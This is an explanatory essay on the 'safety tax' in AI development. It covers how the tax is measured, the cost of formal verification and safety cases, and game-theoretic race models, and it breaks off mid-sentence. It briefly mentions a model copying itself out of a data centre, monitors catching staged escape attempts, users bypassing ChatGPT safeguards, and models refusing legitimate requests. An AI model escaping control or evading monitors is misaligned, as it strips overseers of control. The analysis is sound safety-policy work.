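# Paying a large safety tax on AI development: political feasibility and the reputational cost of unilateral safety commitments

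## What is a safety tax, and what does it mean to pay one?

A safety tax is the extra money, lost performance or delay that a developer accepts to make an AI system safer than the cheapest alternative. Much of the literature uses the term "alignment tax" instead, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. The word "tax" is a metaphor for this burden on careful developers, which careless rivals avoid.

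A safety tax can range from zero to total, as markovial and Dakara explain in their entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. If the tax is zero, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. If the tax is total, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. Both writers expect the real tax to fall somewhere in between, which leaves much room for disagreement about how large it is and who would agree to pay it.

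### Where the idea came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, described an early version of the idea in terms of time in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most intellectual work. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and computing power, one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent, and another that cuts every corner. He argued that the careful project would normally take longer by at least 50 per cent or two years, whichever is less. It would have to build extra components, run longer tests, consult more people before each change, and forgo quick fixes that would be fine if failure were harmless.

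He argued by analogy with space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that was nearly free of bugs but cost 100 times the usual amount per line. These cases support the direction of his claim better than the 50 per cent figure. Nobody has run the two projects side by side, and the figure is a judgement, based on ordinary engineering, about a technology that did not yet exist.

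Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used the term "alignment tax" in a 2020 overview of the field and described two ways to respond to it. The first is for companies and governments to pay the tax by accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned, either because someone persuades them individually or because they reach an agreement. The second is to reduce the tax through research, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. Research doesn't have to eliminate the tax, as long as there is enough political will for developers to pay what remains.

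A year later, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tested language models at the AI company Anthropic with and without a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models significantly worse but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough gauge of its size). On a test of predicting words in a passage, it made models of every size slightly worse. A prompt is one of the mildest interventions, though, and Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive ones might well reduce performance.

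### Performance, development and time

Test scores measure only part of a safety tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds. A performance tax means the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. A development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a trained model to one that is aligned enough to release. Kokotajlo (2020) had already made nearly the same distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, by asking whether a safe system could match its rivals on performance, cost and date.

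Leike's example of a performance tax is InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to follow instructions before it built ChatGPT. Its scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Leike proposes pricing such losses in computing power. If the aligned model has to answer every question twice, and keep the better answer, to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 per cent. (Leike's post has 40, but the first of the four attempts is no extra cost.)

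The performance tax can also be negative. Human evaluators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because a model that tries to help is more useful than one that merely continues text. Developers need no persuading to do this kind of alignment work. Safety becomes a political question when it conflicts with what customers want, as when a model refuses legitimate requests along with dangerous ones.

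The development tax and the performance tax can differ greatly. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an open model with 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. With short, blunt refusals, the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer fell from 60.4 to 0.8 per cent. Average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests also fell, from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent, which is below the 40.8 per cent the model had scored before it learned to reason. Refusals preceded by longer reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 per cent of the harmful questions. Either round of training took under fifteen minutes on eight high-end processors. The development tax was therefore very small, while the performance tax with short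 refusals was severe, and a single figure for the safety tax would have hidden that difference.

Whether a loss like that is permanent is partly a question of method. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

tax = max(0, average reasoning score before safety training − average score after)

and claim to have effectively eliminated it in models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each step of training they compute two directions of adjustment, *s*, which would improve safety, and *r*, which would improve reasoning. If *s* would harm reasoning (their inner product *s·r* is negative), they remove the part that does the harm and use *s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r* instead. The guarantee is a first-order one, good for small steps, and when the directions conflict sharply the correction strips out much of the safety signal as well. Sun and colleagues choose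 their reasoning examples to keep such conflicts rare. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a reason to expect that some conflict may remain. On the assumption that a model represents properties as directions in a space, he defines the tax rate as the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability subspace. It is zero if the two are at right angles and grows as they overlap.

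Development taxes look more manageable. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3. Since most of that effort did not depend on the size of the model, the share should shrink as models grow more expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also includes difficulty of implementation in the tax, and presents it as an advantage of its technique that a developer need only add synthetic text to the existing training data.

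Developers can also use an expensive safety method without raising total costs in proportion. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving costly, very safe systems for the fewer than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such a system cost twenty times as much to run and handled 1 per cent of the work, total running costs would rise by 19 per cent. Someone would have to identify the dangerous tasks in advance. Leike argues that a high tax is also tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't need to win customers. If that research would cost 1 per cent of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise it to 11 per cent.

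Neither device recovers the time that alignment takes. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, and Leike estimated that it could later produce a pretty good model in three months by reusing data and code. He did not expect this saving to last, because developers will need new techniques once models do work that people struggle to evaluate. If alignment research falls behind, the remaining option is to slow or pause AI development, which he called a very difficult coordination problem.

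### A tax that rises and falls

Each of these measurements covers one model at one level of capability. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the tax as something that changes as a technology grows more powerful. Each level of capability needs some level of safety to avert the danger. He measures both by the investment they take, in dollars or months of researchers' time, so the required tax is the ratio of safety investment to capability investment.

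Engineers can solve some problems once and then reuse the solution at little expense, as with error-correcting codes for noisy signals. The required investment levels off and the ratio falls. In computer security, by contrast, each advance in the underlying technology opens new lines of attack, so the spending has to continue. Cotton-Barratt thinks the typical case mixes the two. The required tax climbs to a peak, then settles at a lower level that has to be maintained indefinitely. For AI, he places the peak at the stage when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent (somewhat better than people across the board).

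A developer that spends a steady 10 per cent on safety is therefore adequately protected wherever the curve lies below 10 per cent, but falls dangerously short at the peak if the peak is 60 per cent. Its record while the required tax is low shows little about whether it would pay a high one. The shape of the peak matters as well as its height. *Safety tax functions* suggests that a sudden rise may be harder to coordinate around than a gradual one, because nearly all further work might have to go into safety for a while after a large jump in capability. A short peak may be easier to win support for than a long one, since people are more willing to accept a one-off expense. Developers then have to keep paying whatever tax remains after the peak, despite competition, for as long as the technology is in use.

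Nobody has drawn this curve for AI with real data. Safety is also a matter of degree, so there is a separate curve for each level of risk a society will tolerate. These curves lie far apart where researchers do not know how hard the problem is, so two people who accept the model can still disagree tenfold about the size of the tax.

### Measuring the tax against the lead

A six-week delay may be trivial or crippling, depending on how far ahead the developer is. A more useful measure of the tax's size is the delay divided by the lead, which is the time by which a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival.

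Suppose a developer has a three-month lead over a rival that keeps a steady pace. A six-week safety delay would use half of that lead, and the developer would still be in front when it resumed. A two-year delay to verify the system mathematically, which a formal safety guarantee might require, would leave it twenty-one months behind.

Other forms of the safety tax can be roughly converted into the same unit. If the developer moves a fifth of its computing from capability to safety for a year, and its progress slows in proportion, it loses 2.4 months, or most of its lead, without announcing a pause. Yudkowsky's estimate implies that if a project that cuts corners needs two years, a careful one needs three, so the careful one can finish first only with a head start of more than a year.

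A company may not be able to secure a lead that long alone. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by political will and the time it would allow for safety work. A leading company acting by itself would have two to nine months. A determined United States government might secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation about ten. These figures are planning assumptions, not measurements. Under them, the two-year programme is out of reach for any single company, just about possible for a government, and comfortably achievable only under an international agreement.

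The ratio is based on the assumption that arriving first matters, and Kokotajlo shows how much that depends on the kind of contest. If some level of AI performance sets off very rapid self-improvement, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. If AI instead transforms the economy gradually over decades, the date hardly matters, and lasting differences in cost and performance decide the outcome. The ratio also depends on the rival not slowing down, which a political arrangement might change.

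### What it takes for payment to be feasible

A safety tax is politically feasible if the people with authority over the decision agree to pay it and keep paying as it falls due. Inside a company, those people are the executives, the board and, less directly, the investors. For a law, they are legislators and ministers, who answer to voters.

A developer can pass the test of agreement and later fail the test of continued payment, because the two usually come at different times. A board may promise in a quiet year to hold back any model that its staff cannot show to be safe. The promise requires little of the board that day, since no such model exists. Suppose one arrives two years later, when a rival is four weeks behind and the safety work needs three months. The directors then face a delay three times as long as their lead, and some of them may not have been on the board for the vote. In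 Cotton-Barratt's picture this is the ordinary case, since people agree to the tax when it is low and pay it when it is highest. General support for a safety tax is therefore evidence that people will agree to one, but only weak evidence that they will keep paying it.

Both depend on who else pays the tax. Under a unilateral commitment, a developer binds itself whatever its rivals do. It can start at once without anyone's permission, but each week of delay shortens its lead by a week. In the hypothetical case above, the six-week delay leaves the developer six weeks ahead.

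A conditional commitment takes effect only if rivals accept a similar restriction. If they do, they all stop for six weeks and the developer keeps its three-month lead. The developer therefore gives up much less by agreeing, but the condition may never be met, in which case it never has to stop. Each party also needs a way to check that the others have stopped.

When the law requires a developer to pay the safety tax, the choice belongs to the state. The developer keeps its lead over domestic competitors, but a foreign competitor outside the law still gains the six weeks. Whether the tax continues then depends on the government, which has to enforce the rule against companies that would profit from its repeal, and on whichever government voters elect next.

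## How much would formal safety guarantees cost?

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated safety specification under stated assumptions, or that its probability of failing to do so is below a stated limit. Nobody has produced one for a frontier model (one at or near the highest current level of capability), and there is no reliable estimate of the total cost. The two-year delay in the earlier example was only an assumption. However, engineers have proved much smaller programs correct and published how much work it took, and researchers have described in some detail what a guarantee for AI would have to contain.

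### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead make developers show that the chance of harm is below a limit chosen by society. This requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

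The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller. For a system that deals with people, markets or ecosystems they probably can't, so machine learning would have to produce much of the model and specialists would have to audit it. The most ambitious version derives the model from the laws of physics, which would take an immense amount of computing. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, so they suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe under every one. That caution would probably make the system perform worse, since it must then avoid actions that would be dangerous only if people did something improbable.

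Errors in the world model also accumulate. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone proves that the system stays safe for *n* steps within the model. The system should then stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the maximum chance of failure at each step, is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability that the system stays safe for 1,000 steps is about 90 per cent. If ε is one in 1,000, that probability falls to 37 per cent. A developer can keep it high by running the system for short periods and verifying it again before each one, but must then pay for every verification.

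The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Engineers routinely write specifications for robots that must not hit anything. Specifying that a chatbot should never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system optimising for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues would also like public deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk, and deliberation takes time however good the software becomes.

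The verifier checks the system against the specification, within the world model, and produces a certificate that others can examine. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Reaching that level takes scarce, highly specialised labour even for simple software, although checking a finished proof takes little work and only a few hundred lines of code.

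The expense continues once the system is running. Its outputs must pass the verifier before they take effect. A monitor has to check for signs that the world model is wrong, and where an abrupt shutdown would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a trustworthy backup has to take over.

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless expect the safety tax to fall with time. A developer has to repeat thorough tests for each new model, but it could reuse specifications and verification tools. The tax would then be large at first and modest afterwards. This argument is plausible for successive systems that do the same job. But a frontier model typically does more than its predecessor, and in more settings, so the developer would have to rewrite part of the world model and specification each time. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, it is unclear whether formal guarantees resemble error-correcting codes or computer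 security.

### Replacing the neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro, who both also worked on the 2024 proposal, go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only path that guarantees control of an artificial general intelligence. However clever such a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. If no proof of safety exists, they think a hostile system will very likely find and exploit a weakness.

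Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has three stages. First, developers use AI to discover useful algorithms and knowledge. AI then rewrites these as ordinary code that carries a machine-checkable proof of compliance. Finally, a global standard requires powerful hardware to refuse any program without such a proof. They expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily.

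This would be a far larger tax than anything in the previous section. Developers would have to replace neural networks, which hold nearly all current AI capability, with readable code that recovers the same capability, and nobody has done this for a frontier language model. Chipmakers and data centres would also have to change their hardware, so the tax would extend well beyond the companies that train models. *Provably safe systems* also describes a milder version, in which the neural network stays as it is but must supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends. The developer would then lose only the actions for which the system can find no proof, though for open-ended work that could be most of them.

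Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI would soon make formal safety proofs technically feasible. They cited seL4, an operating-system kernel, as evidence that people could already produce such proofs with "gargantuan effort".

### What it took to verify seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory, runs programs and controls what each program can access. It contains about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. Its developers proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code does exactly what a formal specification requires. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes their later proofs that the compiled program faithfully implements the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules.

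The labour figures vary with what people count. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives a total of about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and thinks doing it again would take fewer than ten. About twelve of the 25 went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest into reusable tools and proof libraries. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. A third, widely circulated version gives 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, but microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) calls it quite incorrect.

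Counting 25 person-years in total, the seL4 team verified about 350 lines of C per person-year. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by team member microkerneldude, reports that the correctness proof alone needed more than 20 lines of proof, almost all handwritten, for each line of C.

Verified software of this kind has cost roughly $200 to $400 a line, or $1.7 million to $3.5 million for a kernel of seL4's size. That is cheaper than a demanding conventional certification, which Trustworthy Systems regards as less trustworthy than a proof and which would cost $8.7 million for seL4 at the industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line. But microkerneldude estimates that verified software costs two to three times as much as ordinary commercial software, which nobody certifies to such a standard, so by that comparison the safety tax is 100 to 200 per cent. These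 estimates come from people with an interest in showing that verification is affordable, but even if the true cost is double, a determined company could pay it for a program this small.

### Why the price does not carry over

At seL4's rate, formally verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,900 person-years. This estimate is optimistic, since ARIA reports that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

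Nobody can yet begin to calculate the cost of formal safety guarantees for a neural network. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, but its behaviour depends on billions of parameters that were set by training and that programmers can't read. Someone could prove that the program multiplies its matrices correctly without knowing whether the model's answers are safe.

The seL4 team had two other advantages: they could write down what each kernel operation should do, and they designed the kernel to make verification tractable. Engineers can also prove each component of a well-designed program correct and combine the results, but the parts of a neural network mostly have no specifications of their own. Dalrymple and colleagues describe verifying a neural network as compositional verification without compositional specifications, and cite methods for inferring what each part must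 do from what the whole system must do. Researchers can already prove some properties of restricted kinds of network. These properties typically concern how outputs relate to inputs, but harm depends on the outputs' effects in the world.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme that she directs, Nora Ammann considers a neural network that controls a power grid. A direct proof that the network keeps the grid stable may be out of reach, but engineers could instead look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system runs, which shows that the system will settle down. The energy of a pendulum slowed by friction is one such quantity. One network can learn a candidate function, and a small trusted program can then check it. This extends proof to some systems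 that contain neural networks, but only where engineers can define the property to be proved, as they can for grid stability. No comparable definition exists for a general assistant that must never help anyone cause serious harm.

### The dispute over world models and specifications

Many critics think proponents of formal guarantees have focused on the wrong obstacle. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a theorem prover could use. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to support strong guarantees about what an AI system will do in the real world.

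Biology is a good test, because Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to refuse any biochemical design that isn't provably safe for humans. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, likens what such proposals demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Much human RNA remains unexplained, and the calculations would also require quantum chemistry. In an earlier objection quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone could prove a realistic system safe in advance, rather than an imagined one that needs an infeasible amount of computing. He adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

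Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

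The last reply is a persuasive case for openness, since a regulator can challenge an assumption only if it can read it. But it doesn't make the guarantee easier to produce, because writing the assumptions down is the hard part. Including uncertainty keeps the guarantee from claiming too much, but if the uncertainty is large, the system may be unable to prove that any useful action is safe. The argument from dangerous plans seems weakest, because the verifier has to limit the consequences of every plan it lets through, while a hostile system needs only one that works. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that no human can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on details of human cells that people can learn only from observation.

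There is much less disagreement about limited tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues propose starting with computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours using AI to build verified tools and software. It objects to treating them as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems, partly because a company that restricted itself to them could not compete.

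### How much AI-written proofs save

AI has begun to reduce the labour of writing proofs, which was seL4's largest cost. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which off-the-shelf language models had to write both a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates part of the proof, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, in SoTA Letters, describes a more practical example, in which a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and prove that decompressing a file always returns the original data.

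Large existing systems have been harder to verify. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes giving two reasoning models a theorem from seL4. Both identified the project but misused one of its specialised proof commands, and several rounds of feedback from the proof checker's error messages did not help. Researchers have since tried more general tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole lemmas to Claude Code, a commercial coding agent with no special training in proof, and letting it choose how to prove them.

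*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) counts about 70,000 proof goals in the verification of the seL4 kernel, or 140,000 across the project's whole history. One proof-writing agent cost an average of $12.60 per problem on standard benchmarks. At that rate, proving the seL4 goals would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Nobody has tested this, and benchmark problems may be easier or harder than the kernel's. Taken at face value, the estimate is not dramatically below the $1.7 million to $3.5 million that seL4's size implies at the usual cost per line, although that figure covers more than proofs.

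AI may save more time than money on formal proofs. Agents can work on thousands of proof goals at once, while a small group of specialists has to take them more or less in turn. Time matters more than money to a frontier developer, because a company that spends billions on computing can afford a few million dollars for proofs but might lose its lead during a delay of several months.

The saving is limited to the proof itself. A small trusted program can check the proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI that found it. But Ammann expects people to rely instead mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which they must still examine carefully. ARIA likewise warns applicants that a specification may be incomplete and that a list of threats may omit real attack methods. AI can propose specifications and produce cases where two of them conflict, but somebody still has to decide which one people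 want.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to try to show that the full approach could work. The programme planned to fund tools for writing proofs, specialised machine learning, and applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", which would block anything it could not verify.

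In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand of its Safeguarded AI programme shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would more likely than not have chosen no winner, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that strand into tools. Ammann, who succeeded him, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

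According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in early December 2026, the £59 million programme has also dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. It is giving £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Its budgets are among the few current prices for this kind of work. The May call offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million for two to four people over 10 to 15 months, with up to £200,000 of computing in each eight-week cycle. A team of four working for 15 months would provide five person-years of labour and could use up to £1.6 million of computing. seL4 took five times as much labour, though the new teams have yet to show that they can verify anything comparable. These sums would pay for verifying software components, not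 for guaranteeing the behaviour of a frontier model, which was closer to the aim of the original gatekeeper plan.

### What ordinary safeguards cost

Developers report that their current safeguards add comparatively little overhead. Many use classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its constitutional classifiers, trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run a model and increased refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For a successor in January 2026, it reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent and a fortyfold reduction in computing compared with a basic classifier that reads the whole exchange. The saving came largely from running a first check that needs little computing on all traffic and passing only suspicious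 exchanges to a more demanding one.

Training a model to refuse can lower its performance much more, as Huang and colleagues found with short refusals. However, Sun and colleagues have since claimed to remove nearly all of that kind of loss.

In both cases the overhead fell sharply within about a year, because engineers could measure it and try again. The safeguards also provide much weaker assurance than a formal guarantee. A classifier that stopped every attack in a trial may fail against one that nobody thought of, and a model's accuracy on a set of harmful questions doesn't limit what it might do on other inputs. A company that compares 1 or 20 per cent more computing with the resources needed for a proof is therefore comparing methods that provide different levels of assurance.

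### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to AI on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training in September 2026.

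Safety cases fall between test results and a formal guarantee because they can draw on both. To show that a model cannot copy itself out of the company's data centre during training, for example, a developer might test whether the model has the necessary skills, measure how often its monitors catch staged attempts, and prove that one small piece of isolation software works as specified. The developer then has to explain how these findings fit together and what would follow if one of them were wrong. None of this requires a mathematical model of the whole world, which is the part of a formal guarantee that critics consider impossible.

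A safety case could still be expensive. Conventional certification of seL4 would have cost more than the proof, because documentation and review also take labour, and a frontier developer would have to revise its case for every substantially new model. The cost depends mostly on the standard of evidence. A developer allowed to rely on tests it already planned to run might need only a few weeks of writing and review. If regulators demanded a proved bound on the chance of catastrophe, as Dalrymple and colleagues would for the most dangerous systems, the cost of the safety case would include the full cost of that guarantee, which is unknown.

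## Why does competition make the tax hard to pay?

A developer that has the resources to pay a safety tax may still refuse, because a rival that skips the tax becomes more likely to win. The developer's choice depends on how much it would gain by skipping the tax, how much a disaster would harm it, and what it expects the rival to do. A small game with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

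### A game with two developers

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each decides whether to pay a safety tax or skip it, without knowing what the other will do. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one skips the tax, the time it saves raises its chance to 80 per cent. The winner causes a disaster 10 per cent of the time if it skipped the tax, and never if it paid. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer loses a further amount, *L*.

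*L* covers only what the developers themselves would lose, such as their existing business or their owners' lives. Harm to everyone else counts only to the extent that the owners care about it or a court makes them pay for it.

A developer's average result for each pair of choices is:

| | Rival pays | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | 50 | 20 − 0.08*L* |
| Developer skips | 72 − 0.08*L* | 45 − 0.1*L* |

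A developer that skips the tax alone wins 80 per cent of the time and keeps the prize after nine in ten of those wins, so its expected prize is 72. The developer that pays the tax has a smaller chance of winning, and its expected prize is 20. Disaster strikes in 8 per cent of these races and hits both developers, so each also loses 0.08*L on average. If both skip the tax, the winner is always a developer that skipped it, so the chance of disaster is 10 per cent.

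If the rival pays the tax, skipping it raises the developer's expected winnings from 50 to 72 and the chance of disaster from zero to 8 per cent. The gain of 22 outweighs the expected loss of 0.08*L* as long as *L* is below 275. If the rival skips the tax, paying it lowers the developer's expected winnings from 45 to 20 but reduces the chance of disaster only from 10 to 8 per cent, because the rival will probably win anyway. Paying is then worthwhile only if 0.02*L* is more than the 25 given up, which requires *L* to be above 1,250.

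Below 275, then, each developer skips the tax no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma. From 275 to 1,250, each pays only if the other pays, which economists call an assurance game. It has two equilibria, both paying and both skipping, in which neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone. Above 1,250, each pays no matter what the other does.

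Trust matters only when *L* is between 275 and 1,250. If *L* is 300, a developer should pay the tax only if it is at least 90 per cent confident that its rival will. The necessary confidence falls to 45 per cent when *L* is 500, and to 8 per cent when *L* is 1,000. Each developer's confidence also depends on how confident it thinks the other is, so two companies that both want to pay the tax may still skip it.

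They may even keep racing when they expect to end up worse off. If *L* is 500 and both skip, each expects to lose 5. Either would expect to lose 20 by paying alone. Leaving the race would raise the expected loss to 50, because the rival would then win unopposed and might cause the disaster anyway.

The thresholds are sensitive to the invented numbers. If skipping led to disaster 1 per cent of the time instead of 10, they would rise to 3,650 and 14,750. Two executives who disagree only about the danger can therefore be playing different games. For a similar reason, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The size of the tax matters at least as much. If skipping raised the chance of winning only to 55 per cent, each developer would pay the tax regardless of what its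 rival did, for any positive *L*, because such a small advantage would not be worth the risk to the prize.

Public statements do little to show whether AI developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Those answers fit an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say the same, since it would also rather have everyone pause than no one. The games differ in whether the company would still stop once its rivals had.

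### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which teams choose how much of the safety tax to pay, not just whether to pay it. Each of *n* teams has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

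A team gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At zero enmity, teams do not mind who wins, while at an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that everyone's capability is public and the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would therefore give the runner-up a payoff of just under *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win would give it *s*(1 − *e*). It overtakes if the former is larger, which happens when *s* is above Δ/*e*. The safest level at which the leader can still be sure of winning is therefore

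*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes only 20 per cent of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can take 50 per cent of full precautions. If enmity is 0.2 or less, it can take every precaution, because the runner-up would rather lose to a safe winner than win dangerously.

Extra rivals are dangerous because each one makes it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. By the same formula, the average gap between the best two of *n* random draws is μ/(*n* + 1). With μ at 1, the average lead is one third between two teams but only one sixth among five.

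More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both take full precautions. Cutting corners would certainly make disaster more likely, but it would change who wins only if the race happened to be close. Once the capabilities are public, teams that are closely matched know it, and they cut nearly all their precautions. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 42 per cent.

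The effect does not hold in every race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studied countries racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. It found that countries have less reason to gamble when they discover they are far apart, and more when they discover they are close. It also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. An AI market in which customers can easily switch to a slightly later model should therefore be safer than one in which the first to arrive keeps everything.

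### When rivals can watch each other

In both the two-developer game and Armstrong and colleagues' model, each developer chooses only once. Real developers can see a rival release a model and change their plans, so a developer may hold back because its rival would otherwise speed up later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that continuously choose a speed between zero and a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm moves beyond the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

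A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard, averaged in a suitable way over the course of a race, compares with two cutoffs:

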